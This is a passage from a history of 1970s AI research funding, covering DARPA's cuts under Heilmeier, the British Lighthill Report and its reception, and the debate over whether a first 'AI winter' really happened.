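Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher who was a graduate student at Stanford in the 1970s, gave the harshest description of the cuts. He told Daniel Crevier, whose history of AI appeared in 1993, that people at DARPA spoke of teaching some researchers a lesson by having their $2 million-a-year contracts "cut to almost nothing". Moravec also blamed the researchers, who in his view had promised DARPA too much, delivered less, and then felt obliged to promise even more in the next proposal.

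Moravec reported what officials threatened, which is weaker evidence than a list of contracts they had cut. IPTO's total stayed flat and 42 percent still went to basic research, so there was no general collapse. Particular groups could still have been ruined, because an office can hold its total steady while moving $2 million from one laboratory to another.

The known losses varied, and none clearly matches Moravec's description. When DARPA ended the speech program, at least five organizations lost a combined $3 million a year, an average of at most $600,000 each. SRI, which had committed heavily to robotics, suffered when DARPA moved money out of that field. Moravec's own laboratory expected roughly level funding in late 1975.

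Feigenbaum's experience was almost the opposite of what Moravec described. He told the Charles Babbage Institute that Heilmeier was "quite harsh on AI" and that proposals were hard to get through, but he remembered no budget cuts, or at most small ones. Licklider, during his second term, had told Feigenbaum he was asking for half as much as he should. Feigenbaum's budget doubled from about $200,000 to $400,000 and, over a longer period, reached about $800,000.

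Feigenbaum was speaking from memory and dated the Heilmeier years to 1973–75, so he may have been thinking partly of an earlier period. He was also unusually well protected. The laboratories had already cited Dendral's success in defending AI when Lukasik questioned the field's value around 1970, and the National Institutes of Health gave Feigenbaum's group and its partners about $1 million a year for Dendral and a shared medical computer. A researcher with a working expert program and a second sponsor had much less to fear from Heilmeier than one who studied robots or formal logic and depended on DARPA.

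Heilmeier recalled promising that DARPA would continue to fund basic research, and the figures show that it did, though at a reduced level, as the laboratories complained. His promise did not specify an amount, and a laboratory whose basic research money fell by 30 percent would have to let people go or move them to applied projects.

When an interviewer asked how many projects had survived his questions, Heilmeier said he didn't really remember and that it would be better to ask how many had changed. That is probably the better question for AI, since most of the money stayed in the field but DARPA had more say over what researchers did with it. Asked about regrets, he said his focus on the silver bullets might have left him too little time for other things. He immediately turned to computer science, where he said people still had inventions to make and the work took longer.

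### Recovery after 1977

Fossum replaced Heilmeier in 1977 and did not share his pessimism about AI. Roland and Shiman write that funding made "some recovery" in 1978 and 1979, although money for basic research still fell short of demand. They also describe 1979 as the low point of IPTO's budget, without reconciling the two statements. Inflation could explain the difference, since consumer prices rose about 11 percent in 1979 and a budget could grow in dollars while buying less.

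When DARPA needed a successor to Russell as head of IPTO in 1979, Kahn said he would take the job only if the office's budget grew, and Fossum readily agreed. Kahn wanted generous funding for basic research and a more modest amount for applied work. He believed that the country had many talented computer researchers whom the cuts of the mid-1970s had left short of money, and that chip design, computer architecture and AI were all close to major advances.

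By 1982 IPTO's budget had reached $82 million, or about $38 million in 1973 dollars, adjusted for consumer prices. If Roberts was right that the office had about $50 million a year by the end of his time there, its budget was still worth less than when he left.

AI's share grew quickly after that, but the old balance between basic and applied work did not return. In 1983 DARPA announced Strategic Computing, a program that was planned to spend $1 billion over ten years on machine intelligence and faster computers. The following year, according to the National Research Council, DARPA spent $21.6 million on basic AI research and $56 million on applied AI. Basic research received about 28 percent of the agency's AI money, a smaller share than basic research had received of IPTO's whole budget in fiscal 1980. Part of the shift was bookkeeping, because DARPA budgeted all of Strategic Computing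 as applied work, including research that Kahn hoped would rebuild the field's foundations.

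## The Lighthill Report and the idea of a first AI winter

British AI researchers had their own dispute over funding shortly before Heilmeier took charge of DARPA, and many histories count it among the causes of the American cuts. It began at the Science Research Council, the main funder of science in British universities. In September 1971 the Council's chairman, Brian Flowers, wrote to James Lighthill to ask for a survey of AI. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician known for his work in fluid dynamics, and he had never worked on AI. Popular accounts sometimes wrongly say that the request came from Parliament.

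Lighthill explained in *Artificial Intelligence* (1972) that applications for AI grants were increasing and involved so many disciplines that the Council wanted a general view. He called his survey a "highly personal view", reached after two months of reading and talking to researchers. The historian Jon Agar notes in *What is science for?* (2020) that Lighthill charged for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day.

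The Council had a reason to welcome a discouraging report. Edinburgh and Sussex, the two main centers, both wanted expensive American computers. In *Brain boxes* (2025), the Royal Society archivist Jon Bushell writes that the Council seems to have worried about the cost. Agar shows that the Council steered Lighthill at the outset. Haigh goes further, writing in his *Communications of the ACM* column that the Council wanted the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country.

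Lighthill may hardly have needed steering, though, and being steered does not mean that his verdict was dictated. Agar argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. According to an obituary that Agar cites, Lighthill held back a pioneering 1952 paper on aerodynamic noise for 16 months to rewrite it for aircraft engine designers.

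### Automation, brains and the bridge between them

Lighthill sorted AI research by purpose into three categories, A, B and C. Category A, advanced automation, covered machines that would replace people at particular tasks, such as reading handwriting, recognizing speech or guiding a missile. Category C was computer-based research on the central nervous system, in which scientists built models of the brain or behavior and compared them with experimental results. The B in Category B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". By a robot he meant any device or program that imitated a human ability without doing a useful job, so a program that stacked imaginary blocks counted as one.

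Lighthill found respectable but disappointing progress in automation and brain research. He thought robot building had failed, and because it was the only link between the other two, he doubted that AI was a coherent field. Over the next 25 years, he expected automation to move closer to engineering, and brain research to move closer to psychology and neurobiology. Agar points out that Michie had drawn almost the same map for the Council in 1965, with two groups of research joined by a bridge that he marked with a question mark.

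The Council published the survey early in 1973 with four replies (*Lighthill Report*, Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, an Edinburgh chemist who had turned to studying the mind, largely agreed with Lighthill, but Michie and Stuart Sutherland, a Sussex psychologist, did not. Sutherland accepted the three categories but made B stand for basic research, whose own aim, he said, was to find the general principles behind intelligent behavior.

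McCarthy made a similar objection in his 1974 *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*. He wrote that Lighthill's categories had no place for the field's main scientific activity, the study of information and problem solving independently of both applications and brains. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. If McCarthy was right, Lighthill judged this work by the wrong test, because he credited it only for what it contributed to automation and brain research.

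That objection doesn't answer Lighthill's evidence of slow progress, and McCarthy accepted some of it. He said AI had so far been "only moderately successful". He also complained that much of the work had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact without explaining how the program works.

### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill offered one general explanation for the disappointments. He thought researchers had failed to recognize the implications of the "combinatorial explosion". As a program is given more pieces of knowledge, the number of ways to combine them grows extremely fast.

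Suppose a program has to find which of its facts together prove a conclusion. It can include or leave out each fact, so every additional fact doubles the number of combinations, and *n* facts give 2ⁿ combinations. The table assumes a computer that checks 1,000 combinations a second.

| Facts | Combinations | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | About 1 million | 17 minutes |
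| 30 | About 1 billion | 12 days |
| 40 | About 1 trillion | 35 years |

A computer a thousand times faster could handle 40 facts in under two weeks, but with 50 facts it would again need about 35 years. This is why Lighthill thought better computers would not rescue programs that proved theorems by general logical methods.

Programs can avoid most of the search by using a heuristic, a rule of thumb for deciding what to ignore. If a heuristic rules out 20 of the 40 facts, the search takes 17 minutes instead of 35 years. Lighthill agreed that such programs could work and praised Dendral as an excellent example. But he thought they succeeded only because people had supplied detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. He considered this dependence a serious setback for the more ambitious versions of AI.

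McCarthy replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He saw programs' need for knowledge of the world as a research problem rather than a defeat, because nobody yet knew how best to represent that knowledge. He conceded that some people had briefly expected too much from general theorem-proving methods.

The strongest challenge to Lighthill's argument was a program by Terry Winograd at MIT that could converse in English about blocks on an imaginary table. Some researchers told Lighthill it had restored their optimism, and he admired it enough to add a postscript. But he observed that a large computer could only just manage a slow conversation about a few blocks, and he expected combinatorial explosion to prevent researchers from extending the method to a much wider subject.

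Lighthill also suggested chess as a way to judge between his pessimism and other people's hopes. The best programs of 1972 played like experienced amateurs, and McCarthy had bet £250 that they would do better by 1978. In 1997, at the end of the 25 years Lighthill's forecast covered, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Search had taken chess programs much further than Lighthill's discussion suggested. But Deep Blue played only chess, so its victory also fits his observation that programs did best in narrow, well-understood subjects.

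### What happened to British research

Lighthill predicted that robot building would lose prestige and then funding as it continued to disappoint, but he did not tell the Council which grants to cut. He gave no costed recommendations, and the published version of his report left out all his comments on particular British projects.

Bushell calls the report's effect "seismic" and writes that British funding for basic AI research dried up quickly. The introduction to the collection by Lighthill and colleagues describes a "massive loss of confidence" among academics and at the Council that lasted almost a decade. The next attempt at a major British program came from a meeting in September 1982, whose proposals became part of the government's Alvey program for computing. Neither account gives figures for grants before and after 1973, so the size of the fall in funding is uncertain.

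British AI research continued after the Lighthill report, although on a smaller scale than its leaders wanted, so popular accounts of a "complete dismantling" overstate the damage. Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex in 1974 and worked on computer vision there. Edinburgh still had an AI group in October 1982, when Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a "significant upgrading" of staff and facilities there.

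Some of Edinburgh's troubles also began before the report. Michie's colleagues competed for computer time and argued over who should do the administration. Richard Gregory, who had done much of it, left for Bristol in 1970, and the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group to a separate department. In a November 1982 letter quoted by Agar, Lighthill claimed that the reorganization after his report had helped AI at Edinburgh "to flourish" while Michie "moved to the sidelines". He was defending his own work, so the letter is poor evidence that AI flourished. It is better evidence that the report helped one side in a local quarrel, a smaller effect than ending AI research nationally.

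### The supposed route to DARPA

The National Research Council makes the fullest argument that the Lighthill report affected American AI, relying on a 1982 study by the sociologist James Fleck. By this account, the report raised doubts about AI in the United States and led the Defense Department to set up a panel called the American Study Group. The panel, which included some leading AI researchers, raised some of the same questions as Lighthill and informed Heilmeier while he was still an assistant director in the Pentagon's research office. DARPA then moved money from robotics to research with a defined mission.

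There is good evidence that Americans knew about the report. Lighthill listed McCarthy, Minsky and Nilsson among the people whose work or comments he had used. In May 1973, according to Agar's notes, Nilsson and ten others from SRI, Stanford, MIT and the University of Southern California wrote to Flowers. Charles Rosen, the head of SRI's AI center, wrote two weeks later. McCarthy argued with Lighthill in a televised debate in London that year. ARPA took part in a research meeting at Firbush, beside Loch Tay in Scotland, and the June 1972 issue of the newsletter *Firbush News* reproduced a letter from Lighthill, so someone at the agency may have heard of his inquiry before he finished it.

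The American Study Group is much harder to document. The National Research Council doesn't name the panel's members or give a date or title for any report by it. Popular histories that mention the group cite the Council, so they provide no independent evidence. Denicoff recalled that Heilmeier asked the Jasons to examine AI, but that review is only loosely similar. The Jasons were general scientific advisers rather than leaders of AI, and Denicoff said Heilmeier requested the review because he already doubted the field. Fleck may have had a real panel in mind, perhaps an informal one, but without a document nobody can tell what it concluded or whether Lighthill prompted it.

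The link to Heilmeier is plausible, though he was already hearing other complaints about IPTO in that office. The final step also has some support, because SRI did lose robotics money. But a director looking for early military results could have made the same decision without reading Lighthill.

Lighthill and IPTO had different objections. Lighthill argued that general-purpose AI was failing as science, while IPTO questioned the military use of Stanford's formal reasoning work rather than its scientific quality. Lighthill approved of studying the brain for the sake of knowledge, which would have done poorly under Heilmeier's questions. Lighthill also wrote in 1972 that large spending on recognizing ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted", yet Heilmeier included speech among his aims in 1975.

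The American pressure had also started before the Council published Lighthill's survey. Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment in 1969, more than three years earlier, and Lukasik was questioning the value of AI around 1970. Haigh thinks it unclear whether an attack on one controversial British laboratory caused an international collapse. He misdates the amendment to 1973, and the correct date strengthens his doubts, because the American move towards military relevance can then be explained without Lighthill's survey.

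Licklider and Heilmeier both explained the dispute without relying on Lighthill. In the Easter message, Licklider attributed the new policy to a demand for military buyers and visible returns, and in 2007 Heilmeier complained of missing proposals and reports. Licklider was warning researchers about the objections they would have to meet, so if Heilmeier had been using Lighthill's arguments, the message would have been a natural place to discuss them. Lighthill's report may still have had an indirect influence. Licklider had little need to remind McCarthy and Nilsson of a report they had already disputed, and Heilmeier, speaking more than 30 years later, may have forgotten or never known where some of the Pentagon's doubts came from.

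Lighthill's report probably gave American skeptics, who already had their own reasons for doubt, a respected scientist to cite. There is no good evidence that it changed any particular DARPA budget.

### How the 1970s became a winter

Nobody involved in these disputes called them an AI winter at the time. Histories usually trace the phrase, a comparison with nuclear winter, to a 1984 panel in Austin, Texas, whose discussion appeared as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Companies were then investing heavily in AI, and the panel was worried about what might happen next. Drew McDermott of Yale opened by describing "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. They worried that excessive expectations would end in disaster.

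The warning seemed to come true when the market for AI products collapsed in the late 1980s, and the phrase came to refer to that collapse. Writers then applied it to earlier events. Jim Howe's history of AI at Edinburgh, usually dated to 1994, used "AI Winter" for the decade of lost confidence that followed the Lighthill Report, mainly in Britain and to a lesser extent in the United States. Later summaries dated the period to 1974–1980 and included the DARPA cuts alongside the British ones. Haigh thinks online summaries did more than scholarly histories to establish this version.

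The 1970s may have been hard for AI researchers even though the label "AI winter" came later. McDermott's uneasy colleagues were the ones who had worked in AI before the boom, and they may have been remembering that hardship. But using one label for the British and American cuts makes them look like a single event, although different institutions made them for partly different reasons.

### More members and level money

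Haigh argues that there was no first winter. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978 it had 3,500, or one in every eleven ACM members. Its membership grew by an average of about 23 percent a year during what should have been the worst years of the winter, compared with about 19 percent a year from 1969 to 1973. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978.

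Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the international AI conference in 1977, and researchers founded the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in 1979. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books during the 1970s, after stalling in the mid-1960s, which histories usually describe as a golden age. The phrase's frequency is weaker evidence than the rest because it reflects criticism of AI as well as praise.

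The membership figures are good evidence against a general loss of interest, but they do not measure research money, since a student or a company programmer could join SIGART without a grant. More members could even make a shortage worse. If AI funding had stayed level from 1973 to 1978, funding per SIGART member would have fallen by almost two thirds, before adjusting for inflation. Most members probably never expected money from DARPA, but the calculation illustrates how a field could grow while its researchers found support harder to get.

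Haigh accepts that the leading laboratories may have suffered. He suggests that they shaped the field's memory of the decade because their researchers gave the keynote talks and wrote the memoirs. Still, these laboratories' losses mattered out of proportion to how many there were, because DARPA supplied most of the field's support and the large laboratories had trained many of the people who were taking AI to other universities. At the 1977 conference, Simon and his former students gave three of the nine invited papers, and a student of one of those students gave another.

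Recent accounts vary in how much of the new research they use. In a December 2025 article, Bushell uses Agar's findings to question how independent Lighthill was, but keeps the traditional story of a sudden British collapse and makes no claim about DARPA. Popular online summaries in 2026 still present 1974–1980 as one of two major winters and still include the American Study Group, although some now quote Haigh's membership figures further down.
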